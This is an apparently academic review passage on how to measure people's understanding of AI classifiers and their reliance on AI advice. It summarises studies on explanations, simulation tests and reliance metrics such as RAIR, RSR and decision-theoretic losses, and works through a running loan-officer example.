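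The colleague knows part of what *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the error boundary, which separates the cases an AI gets right from those it gets wrong. The boundary's parsimony is how simply someone can describe it, so "wrong about doctors under 35" is more parsimonious than a list of six conditions. Its stochasticity is how inconsistent the errors are, for example if the classifier is wrong about only some of the doctors under 35. The paper's experiments showed that people form a mental model of the boundary more easily when it is simple and the AI errs consistently.

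They also examine dimensionality, the number of features that describe each case. With more features, there are more groups the classifier could be wrong about. Suppose each applicant has d yes-or-no features, and the classifier is wrong about one group that some of those features define. The definition can require each feature, rule it out or ignore it, so there are 3^d − 1 possible groups, excluding the group of all applicants. That makes 26 groups for three features and 6,560 for eight. If the classifier is right on 80 percent of 20 practice cases, the officer has only four errors from which to find the right group.

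*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test a system on different kinds of cases and tell users how well it performs on each, so that users don't have to discover this themselves. Such a description can reveal part of the error boundary, which separates the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong, without explaining how the AI works. In most tests of explanations, however, people are asked to predict the AI's outputs, not its errors.

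### Predicting what the AI will do

In forward simulation, a participant sees an input, such as a loan application, and predicts the AI's output. She doesn't need to put her mental model into words, and the researcher can score her answers objectively. But a correct prediction doesn't reveal the reason behind it. If the AI uses debt, and applicants with large debts also tend to have short job histories, she may predict correctly while believing that the AI uses job history.

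Counterfactual simulation is a better test of whether a participant knows what determines the AI's output. She sees an application and the AI's prediction, then predicts what the AI would do if, say, the debt were 6,000 dollars instead of 14,000. If she wrongly thinks the AI uses job history rather than debt, she will expect no change. However, the altered cases can be unrealistic, and she may learn little from them about the cases she will meet at work.

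Forward simulation can also make explanations look more useful than they are. Some explanations include the AI's output or strongly hint at it, so participants can read off the answer. Participants may instead answer the original question themselves and assume that the AI agrees. If an AI classifies 90 percent of movie reviews correctly, someone who judges every review correctly will predict 90 percent of its outputs without knowing anything about the AI.

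Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed an experiment to avoid both problems. Participants first studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the AI's predictions, but no explanations, and then predicted the AI's output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made predictions for the same new cases again. Because the explanations concerned only the practice examples, they couldn't reveal the AI's output for the new cases. The researchers also chose cases so that the AI was wrong as often as it was right, so guessing the true label didn't help participants predict the AI's output.

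The counterfactual test had a similar before-and-after design. Participants saw a case, its true label, the AI's prediction and an altered version of the case, then predicted the AI's output for the altered version. They later repeated this with an explanation of the original prediction. For example, the AI classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept the funny moment. One explanation showed that "funny" and "moment" had pushed the AI toward a positive prediction, which correctly suggested that the output would stay the same.

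The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers. The AIs classified movie reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Hase and Bansal compared five types of explanation:

- LIME lists the features that most affected a prediction, with a weight for each.
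- Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction would very probably stay the same.
- Prototype shows the most similar case that the AI has stored.
- Decision boundary shows a series of small edits that would reverse the prediction.
- Composite combines the other four.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw explanations. The two middle columns group the answers by type of data, and the last two group them by type of test. Bold marks the statistically significant changes.

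| Explanation | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Accuracy before explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

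Only two of the 20 changes were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. No participants repeated the task without explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the same material twice. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples, which may be why forward simulation improved so little.

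Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the AI "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted participants' accuracy. For movie reviews, they estimated that raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. LIME and the composite received the highest ratings, but the composite produced no significant improvement on any measure.

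### Giving credit for near misses

Right-or-wrong scoring works for a classifier with two possible outputs, but it loses information when there are many. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) asked 86 people to predict an AI's next move in a game like tic-tac-toe on a 36-square board. With that many options, almost everyone may get the hard predictions wrong, including people who understand the AI fairly well. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that two explanations are equally good.

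Their solution, a measure called "Loss in Value", is V(a) − V(p), where V is the value the AI assigns to a move, a is the AI's chosen move and p is the participant's prediction. Suppose the AI values its chosen square at 0.62. A participant who predicts a square worth 0.60 loses 0.02, while one who predicts a square worth 0.10 loses 0.52. Right-or-wrong scoring would count both predictions as equally wrong.

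Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, used the measure to compare two versions of the explanations for such a game. Their 69 participants each made 17 predictions. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a visible difference between the versions on one prediction, while Loss in Value showed differences on six. The researchers identified these differences from plots, so they are weaker evidence than six statistically significant results would be.

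Participants' comments helped to explain the pattern. One version listed the five moves the AI had rated highest on its previous turn. In three of the six cases, the game had changed little since then, so a move from the old list was usually a good prediction. In the other three, the game had changed sharply, and people who had seen the list did worse because they kept choosing from it.

Loss in Value requires an AI that assigns a value to every option. People who play the game well can also score well on this measure without knowing anything about the AI, since strong players and strong AIs often prefer similar moves. Hamid and colleagues also graded participants' written accounts of how the AI worked, which is one way to check whether a good score reflects knowledge of the AI.

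### A model that people could predict but did not follow more

If people can predict an AI better, they might use its advice better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added the results.

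In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to one of five groups. Four groups had a model that estimated apartment prices from either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and was either clear, with its formula on the screen, or a black box. The fifth group had no model. The researchers chose typical apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded price, so differences among the four groups with a model came from how the researchers presented it, not from the quality of its advice.

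After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict (g), saw its actual prediction (m), and then gave their own estimate of the price (u). |m − g| measures how well they simulated the model, and |m − u| measures how far they departed from its prediction.

People with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions best, with an average error of $132,000. People's average error was $206,000 with the two-feature black box, $239,000 with the eight-feature black box, and $261,000 with the clear eight-feature model. Showing people the whole formula therefore helped them guess the model's predictions only when the formula was short.

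Participants who saw the clear two-feature model could simulate it better, but they did not follow it more closely. On typical apartments, their final estimates differed from the model's by an average of $155,000, compared with $151,000 for participants who saw the eight-feature black box, which is not a significant difference. Following the model more closely would have helped participants, because it was more accurate than they were.

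The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not see the formula, although the researchers had expected them to notice the problem more easily. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical US levels.

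In a third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. This time, those shown a clear model were no worse at correcting its mistakes. The researchers suspected that in the first two experiments, people who saw the formula had too much on the screen to notice the odd layout, and that estimating prices beforehand had drawn their attention to it. Another possibility was that people in those earlier experiments had stuck close to their own guesses of what the model would predict. Those with a black box seem to have wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so their guesses were lower and closer to a sensible price. Staying close to those guesses may have protected them from the model's error.

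The fourth experiment left out the guessing step and gave half of its 800 participants a message when an apartment was unusual. People with a clear model again did worse at correcting the inflated prices, but only when they didn't get the message. Since nobody had made a guess to stick to, the better explanation is that these people overlooked the unusual layout. The formula contained everything they needed to see the problem, but they also had to notice that it would fail for this apartment.

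These experiments paid a flat fee, and people with their own money at stake might have examined the apartments and the formula more carefully.

### How accurate an explanation has to be

The formula on the screen in these experiments was exact, whereas many explanations of complex models are approximations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much fidelity people need in order to learn what an AI does. (Whether fidelity affects trust is a separate question.)

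The researchers recruited 200 people through Prolific, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed them wavy line graphs that an AI had supposedly sorted into Class A and Class B. There was no AI, and the researchers generated each line from random movements, then added either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) somewhere along it. The random movements produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants couldn't tell by eye which one mattered. A heatmap, which uses color to mark the parts of an input that drove the output, showed participants where to look but not which class to choose.

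Because the researchers had placed the peak or valley themselves, they could set the heatmap's fidelity exactly. At 100 percent, the highlighted area covered the true location. At 85, 70 and 55 percent, the researchers shifted the area sideways so that only that share of it overlapped the true location. Each participant saw only one level of fidelity. In 20 training trials, participants predicted the class and then learned the AI's answer. In 20 test trials, they received no feedback, and their score was the share of predictions they got right. Guessing would give 50 percent on average.

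| Fidelity | People | Average test score | Described the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Scores at 70 and 55 percent fidelity were clearly lower than at 100 percent. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Scores did not fall significantly further between 70 and 55 percent, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 percent, below which more errors in the explanation make little difference. But the average score at 70 percent was only 4.4 points above guessing, so it had little room to fall, and an easier task might have shown a steadier decline.

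Participants' scores were more divided than the averages suggest. With perfect explanations, 23 of the 51 people scored at least 80 percent, while many others stayed near 50. At 70 and 55 percent fidelity, nobody scored above 75. Poorer explanations therefore reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Many people were still guessing even with a perfect heatmap, perhaps because they had yet to discover that the shape under the highlighted area was what counted. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the colors.

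Some people predicted well but described the wrong rule. Of the 23 high scorers who received perfect explanations, 12 correctly mentioned peaks or valleys, nine described something else, such as the overall trend of the line, and two reported no pattern. Luck is unlikely to explain the nine, because someone who guesses has about a 0.6 percent chance of getting at least 16 of 20 right, which works out to 0.3 expected scores that high among 51 people. The nine may have learned to recognize the shapes without being able to name them, or they may have had a wrong theory that usually gave the right answer. The written descriptions were also hard to grade, and the two researchers grading them initially disagreed on 27 of 200.

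The reverse also occurred at 85 percent fidelity, where nine of the 17 people who described the correct rule scored below 80 percent. Knowing the rule is of limited use if the heatmap sometimes points slightly to one side of where the rule applies.

Participants also rated their own understanding, and these ratings fell much less than their test scores as fidelity dropped. At full fidelity, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55 percent fidelity, 37 percent still agreed, although the group's average score was barely above guessing. The correlations between test scores and five ratings of the explanations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 at full fidelity and were mostly near zero at lower levels. Even at full fidelity, the ratings were related to performance mainly among people who scored at least 80 percent, so people who had not understood the AI generally couldn't tell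 that they hadn't. Users of real systems seldom know an explanation's fidelity, so they can't tell whether their sense of understanding is reliable.

Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a heatmap at 70 percent fidelity is useless or worse than no explanation. It also used only one very simple rule and one kind of error. Real explanations can be wrong in ways that mislead people more, such as consistently highlighting the same irrelevant feature.

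### Different reasoning behind the same score

A score doesn't show how a person arrived at their predictions. Researchers can ask a few dozen people to think aloud, but not hundreds on every trial. Two studies from 2026 therefore used cognitive models, computer programs that imitate steps in human reasoning, to infer how people had used explanations.

In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 20 students thought aloud while predicting an AI's outputs, such as whether it would classify a wine as high or low quality. Some saw importance scores, which show how much each feature mattered but not which output it favored. Of these students, some looked at the most important features and recalled earlier wines with similar values. Others worked out which output each feature favored and added up the scores in their heads. A few looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the wine's actual properties,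 which is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value. Some got confused and stopped using the scores.

The researchers wrote a program for each strategy, tested 335 people online, and identified the program that best fit each set of 18 answers a person gave. When people saw importance scores, a program that added up the scores fit best in 37 to 39 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, and one that ignored the explanation fit best in another 22 to 35 percent. Random answering was the best fit for 14.2 percent of all participants.

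On one dataset, about people's incomes, participants who added up the scores did significantly better than those who ignored them. But participants who compared similar cases did not differ significantly in accuracy from those who misread the scores as a pattern in themselves. Very few participants misread the scores, so the study could have missed a real difference. Still, someone who sees only a participant's test score could easily mistake one kind of reasoning for the other.

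*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two kinds of explanation: rules, shown as a tree of yes-or-no conditions, and weights, which participants could multiply by each feature and add up. After a think-aloud study with 24 students, 340 people online did forward simulation and a harder kind of counterfactual task, in which they had to change one feature themselves to switch the AI's output, rather than predict the effect of a given change.

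People shown weights tended to do this either by calculating the change from the numbers on the screen or by relying on a rough sense of which features pushed the output in which direction. In the cognitive model's simulations, the two methods were about equally accurate, at 50.3 and 47.3 percent for wine and 44.9 and 48.9 percent for mushrooms. Only the second method still works once the explanation is gone, because the calculation requires the numbers. Two people may therefore get the same score even though one has learned something about the AI and the other only knows how to read its explanation.

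In the forward task, people given rules also did better when they could see them. They correctly predicted 78.7 percent of the AI's outputs for mushrooms with the rules visible and 63.9 percent from memory. Hiding the explanation made no significant difference for people given weights. Testing people only with explanations on the screen could therefore make rules seem better for understanding than they are, because part of their advantage is that they are easy to look up.

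In both studies, the researchers inferred people's strategies from their answers, and a strategy that the researchers never programmed might fit some people better. Both studies also excluded people who failed comprehension questions (165 in *CoAX* and 300 in *Rules or Weights?*), so ordinary users may well misread explanations more often than the participants did.

### Whether better understanding leads to better-placed trust

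Forward simulation tests whether the officer can guess the classifier's prediction, but that prediction is already on her screen when she decides on a loan. Being able to guess it helps her only if she can use the same knowledge to tell when the prediction is likely to be wrong. That requires knowing something about lending as well as the classifier. If she knows that the classifier predicts default for anyone with large debts, and that young doctors usually repay theirs, she can work out that it will usually be wrong about young doctors with large debts.

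Most simulation tests leave out this last step. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the supposed AI was always right, so participants had no error boundary to learn. Hase and Bansal included many AI errors, but gave participants credit for predicting the AI's output whether or not they recognized that it was wrong. A more direct test would ask the officer, before she sees the classifier's advice, how likely it is to be right about this applicant. Comparing her answers with the classifier's actual accuracy for salaried applicants, young doctors and other groups would show how well calibrated her trust is where it affects her decisions.

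For now, the best evidence on the link between understanding and trust comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, and it does not support the idea that better understanding is enough. Their participants learned to predict a simple model's output, but they followed its good advice no more closely and were often worse at rejecting its bad advice. The study measured reliance, not trust as an attitude, but people whose trust had become better placed should have departed further from the model's inflated prices. A message that an apartment was unusual did help participants do this. Understanding can improve trust if it includes where the AI fails, but people also have to recognize those cases when they meet them.

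## Measures of whether people follow AI advice

In the apartment experiments, researchers measured reliance by how far people's price estimates were from the model's. Most other experiments ask people to choose between fixed answers, so researchers can count how often people follow the AI. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers that tried to measure whether people follow AI advice when they should. The papers used many different counts, and a person who looks careful on one can look gullible on another.

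### Agreement and switching

Suppose a loan officer judges 100 past applications in two-stage trials. Her first answers are right in 70 cases, and the classifier's are right in 80.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right at first | 60 | 10 |
| Officer wrong at first | 20 | 10 |

With only two possible answers, the officer and the classifier agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. This happens in 70 cases, and she keeps her answer in all of them. In the 30 cases where they disagree, she switches to the classifier's answer in 14 of the 20 where it is right and in 4 of the 10 where it is wrong. Her final answers are right in 80 cases, made up of 60 where both were right from the start, 14 where she correctly switched and 6 where she correctly kept her own answer.

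The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. Here it is (60 + 10 + 14 + 4) / 100 = 0.88. In 70 of the 88 matches, the officer had already given the same answer, so the high fraction doesn't show that she relied heavily on the AI. If she had ignored the advice completely, her agreement fraction would still have been 0.70.

The switch fraction leaves out this overlap by counting only the cases where her first answer differed from the AI's. She switched to the AI's answer in 18 of those 30 cases, so her switch fraction is 0.60. Researchers often report both fractions, especially in experiments on how an AI's accuracy affects trust.

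Neither fraction measures whether she switched in the right cases. If she had instead switched in only 8 of the 20 cases where the classifier was right and in all 10 where it was wrong, her agreement fraction would still be 0.88 and her switch fraction 0.60. But her final accuracy would be 68 percent, lower than her accuracy alone.

### Separate rates for right and wrong advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates to solve this problem. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which she switched:

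RAIR = 14 / 20 = 0.70

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where she was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her answer:

RSR = 6 / 10 = 0.60

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone could in practice, because some AI errors are random and impossible to spot.

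Reporting only one of the two rates can be misleading. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included similar examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The examples may have made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

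One way to combine the rates is to use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to AI advice. The hit rate is how often people accept right advice, and the false alarm rate is how often they accept wrong advice. The officer's hit rate is her RAIR, 0.70, and her false alarm rate is 1 − RSR, or 0.40. The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Her d′ is 0.524 − (−0.253), or about 0.78. A value of zero would mean she switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong.

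### An experiment with fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tried out their two rates in an experiment on explanations. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a classifier's advice. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw the words that had most influenced the classifier. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct answer on top of a fixed fee. They practiced on two reviews with feedback but received none on the other 16, and nobody told them the classifier's accuracy.

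The classifier labeled 86 percent of reviews correctly, but the researchers selected eight it got right and eight it got wrong. They analyzed the answers of 199 people.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust rating (1–7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

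The increase in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the small fall in RSR could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced under-reliance without making people follow more bad advice. They also take the high RSR as a sign that participants were good at recognizing wrong advice.

That second interpretation is doubtful, because people who seldom switch will have a high RSR even if they can't tell good advice from bad. Without explanations, participants switched in 29.6 percent of the cases where the advice would have corrected them and in 28.1 percent of those where it would have misled them, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. With explanations, the rates were 38.9 and 30.6 percent. This larger gap is a better sign that explanations helped, but the researchers tested the two rates separately and did not test the gap.

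Individual scores in this experiment are also imprecise. If people are wrong about 45 percent of the eight reviews that the classifier gets right, each person's RAIR depends on fewer than four decisions, and a single switch can move it by more than 25 percentage points. The classifier was also right on only half of the reviews in the experiment, which is below the 60 percent accuracy that Vereschak and colleagues recommend as a minimum for studying trust.

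*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested directly whether explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad. Adding written explanations raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. But explanations made people follow the advice more by a similar amount whether the AI was right or wrong. People given the second form of advice overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that was not significant. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more can raise such a score, even if they are no better at spotting its errors.

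### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis sort the papers in their review into three views of appropriate reliance. Ten papers take what they call the traditional view, in which people should end up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Ten take the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which covers only cases where a person's first answer differs from the advice. Two take the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023 and which concerns whether the AI's influence helps or harms people's decisions.

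The table shows how each view classifies the eight possible outcomes, with the number of times each occurs among the officer's 100 cases.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
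| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
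| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The word "over-reliance" can therefore refer to very different numbers. In the traditional view, the officer over-relied in 14 of the 20 cases with wrong advice, or 70 percent. The appropriateness view includes only the 10 of those cases in which she was right at first, and she over-relied in 4 of them, or 40 percent. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula that divides these 4 cases by all 30 disagreements, which gives 13 percent. Under-reliance varies in the same way. She under-relied in 6 cases, which is 7.5 percent of the 80 cases with right advice, 30 percent of the 20 of those in which she was wrong at first, and 20 percent of the 30 disagreements. Readers can't compare figures from two papers without checking the denominators.

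Another weakness of the traditional view is that, for yes-or-no questions, its share of appropriate cases always equals final accuracy, here 80 percent, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one.

The dominance view has confusing labels, since it calls switching to a correct answer "beneficial over-reliance", but it makes the effect of the advice easy to see. The classifier corrected 14 of the officer's errors and caused 4 new ones, a net gain of 10 that raised her accuracy from 70 to 80 percent.

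### Why the first answer matters

A researcher needs only the advice, the final answer and the truth to apply the traditional view. The other two views also require the answer the person would have given without the AI. In 10 of the officer's cases, she and the classifier were both wrong from the start. In 4 others, she changed a right answer to a wrong one because of the classifier's advice. A researcher without her first answers could not tell these two groups apart. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the difference matters ethically, because the AI caused the mistake in the 4 cases but only failed to prevent it in the other 10.

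This is why 20 of the 22 papers used two-stage trials, which were much less common among the papers in the older and broader review by Vereschak and colleagues.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) both leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. The drawback is that advice can affect her even when it confirms what she thought. The officer might have looked again at some of the 10 applications that she and the classifier both got wrong if the classifier hadn't agreed with her. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people scrutinized an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. The traditional view at least counts these cases, although it may attribute errors to the AI that the AI didn't cause.

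Schemmer and colleagues suggest that RAIR may have been low in their experiment because people tend to stick to their first answers. Thinking about a case before seeing the advice may also reduce over-reliance.

Researchers can instead estimate what people would have answered by giving the same cases to a control group without an AI. *Beyond AI advice* does this for experiments that didn't record first answers. Suppose 60 percent of the control group judge an application correctly, compared with 84 percent of people who receive correct advice. The advice could have raised accuracy by at most 40 percentage points and raised it by 24, so the estimated hit rate is 24 / 40 = 0.60. This method doesn't disturb the task, but it gives only a group average and can't show which people the advice persuaded.

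### Numerical answers and questions without a right answer

When people answer with a number, they can follow advice partway. Suppose the officer first estimates an applicant's chance of default at 30 percent, then sees the classifier's estimate of 70 percent and settles on 50 percent. Her weight of advice is the distance she moved divided by the distance from her first estimate to the advice, (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5.

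*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adapted RAIR and RSR to numerical estimates by setting a threshold for the weight of advice, above which a person counts as relying on the AI. At a threshold of 0.01, almost any movement toward the advice counts as reliance, while at 0.99 people have to adopt the advice almost entirely. The officer would count as relying on the classifier at 0.01 but not at 0.99. No single threshold is clearly correct, so the researchers reported results for several.

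When a question has no agreed right answer, such as whether to move abroad for a partner, researchers can still count agreement and switching, but they can't calculate RAIR, RSR or accuracy. This is a growing problem as people ask chatbots for personal and strategic advice. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes "reliance certificates", which record how well a recommendation is supported when someone probes it in different contexts. It is still unclear how people should use them.

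### Wrong advice that was worth following

The measures of appropriate reliance described so far all score a decision by how it turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects to it with an example about loans. Two applications are identical, and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay. One repays and the other defaults. Graded by outcome, following the advice was appropriate for the first and inappropriate for the second, even though nobody could have told the applications apart.

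Some researchers prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which a person should follow the AI whenever she can expect it to do better than she would. If she is right 60 percent of the time and the AI is right 99.999 percent of the time, following it is sensible whenever she is unsure, even in the rare case where it turns out to be wrong.

Reliance that scores well when graded by outcome doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80 percent of the time and Blake 50 percent. They get advice from an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time, but its explanations let them recognize every correct answer it gives. Both accept the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise use their own. Their reliance is nearly perfect when graded by outcome, but Avery is right 82 percent of the time and Blake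 55 percent.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can show a decision was flawed only by comparing it with the best one available on the information the participant had. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry. To show that she chose badly, a researcher must have told her enough to work out how likely rain was and how the study would score her choice. The paper examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which concluded that people's decisions were flawed. Only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, to support that conclusion.

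### Comparison with a rational decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned the idea of judging strategies into formulas. They compare a real person with an imagined rational decision-maker who sees each case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each answer is right for cases of that kind, and chooses between the two. The comparison shows how much better the person could have done and where the loss came from.

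The reliance level γ is the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H)

Here a is the final answer, y_AI is the AI's answer, and y_H is the person's own answer. In a two-stage trial with yes-or-no answers, γ equals the switch fraction, so the loan officer's γ is 0.60.

The rational baseline R₀ is the best score possible by always using the same source:

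R₀ = max(E[S(y_H, y)], E[S(y_AI, y)])

S is the score for an answer when the truth is y, and E is the expected value. With one point for each correct answer, the officer alone scores 70 and the classifier scores 80, so R₀ = 80.

The rational benchmark R is the best score possible by choosing the better source for each kind of case. If v is everything the decision-maker can see about a case, then

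R = E[max(E[S(y_H, y) | v], E[S(y_AI, y) | v])]

To calculate R for the officer, we need to know more about the 30 disagreements. Suppose that 15 concern salaried applicants, and the classifier is right about 14 of them. The other 15 concern self-employed applicants, and the classifier is right about 6 of them and the officer about 9. The rational decision-maker follows the classifier for salaried applicants and the officer for self-employed ones. With the 60 cases that both get right, she scores 60 + 14 + 9 = 83. The gap between benchmark and baseline, Δ = R − R₀, is 3 points, which is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources instead of always following the classifier.

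The rational decision-maker follows the classifier in 15 of the 30 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 0.50. The officer over-relies, because she follows it in 18, a level of 0.60. To find out how much this lowers her score, Guo and colleagues calculate Rₘ, the best score she could expect at her own reliance level. She would get that score by following the classifier for all 15 salaried applicants and 3 of the self-employed ones. She could expect 14 correct answers for the salaried applicants. For the self-employed, she could expect 3 × 6/15 = 1.2 from following the classifier and 12 × 9/15 = 7.2 from keeping her own answers. Rₘ is therefore 60 + 14 + 1.2 + 7.2 = 82.4.

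Her actual score, B, is 80. The framework divides the shortfall from the benchmark into two losses, each measured as a share of Δ:

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / Δ = (83 − 82.4) / 3 = 0.2

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / Δ = (82.4 − 80) / 3 = 0.8

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The officer could gain at most 0.6 points by following the classifier less often, but could gain 2.4 by learning which advice to follow.

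The officer has some ability to tell good advice from bad, since she could have expected to score only 76 if she had picked her 18 switches at random. But she scored no more than she would have by always following the classifier. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if a person with an AI does better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance. The officer just misses this standard, because the 6 cases where she was right to resist the classifier only offset the 6 where she was wrong to.

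### What changed when researchers reanalyzed old experiments

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI of similar ability. Explanations did not improve their results, and the original researchers suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have done little good.

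Lai and Tan (2019) had people judge hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Even a perfectly rational person would have scored only slightly higher by choosing when to overrule the AI than by always following it. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together than either does alone.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's advice immediately, while others first made their own prediction. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first may bring people closer to the right overall rate of following advice without helping them choose when to follow it. This is further evidence that two-stage trials can alter the reliance researchers want to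 measure.

### What people could have known

The rational benchmark depends on which differences between cases a person could have noticed. In the loan example, a person could see two kinds of applicants, salaried and self-employed. In real experiments, the cases may be long texts, and no two are alike, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower limit for the benchmark.

Guo and colleagues calculate the upper limit by treating every case as its own group, so the rational decision-maker always knows whether the person or the AI was right. For the lower limit, a program groups similar cases, and the decision-maker knows only how well the person and the AI each do within a group. The number of groups has to be small enough for the results to hold in data that the program hasn't seen. The main results of the three reanalyses used the upper limit, and the conclusions also held with the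 lower one.

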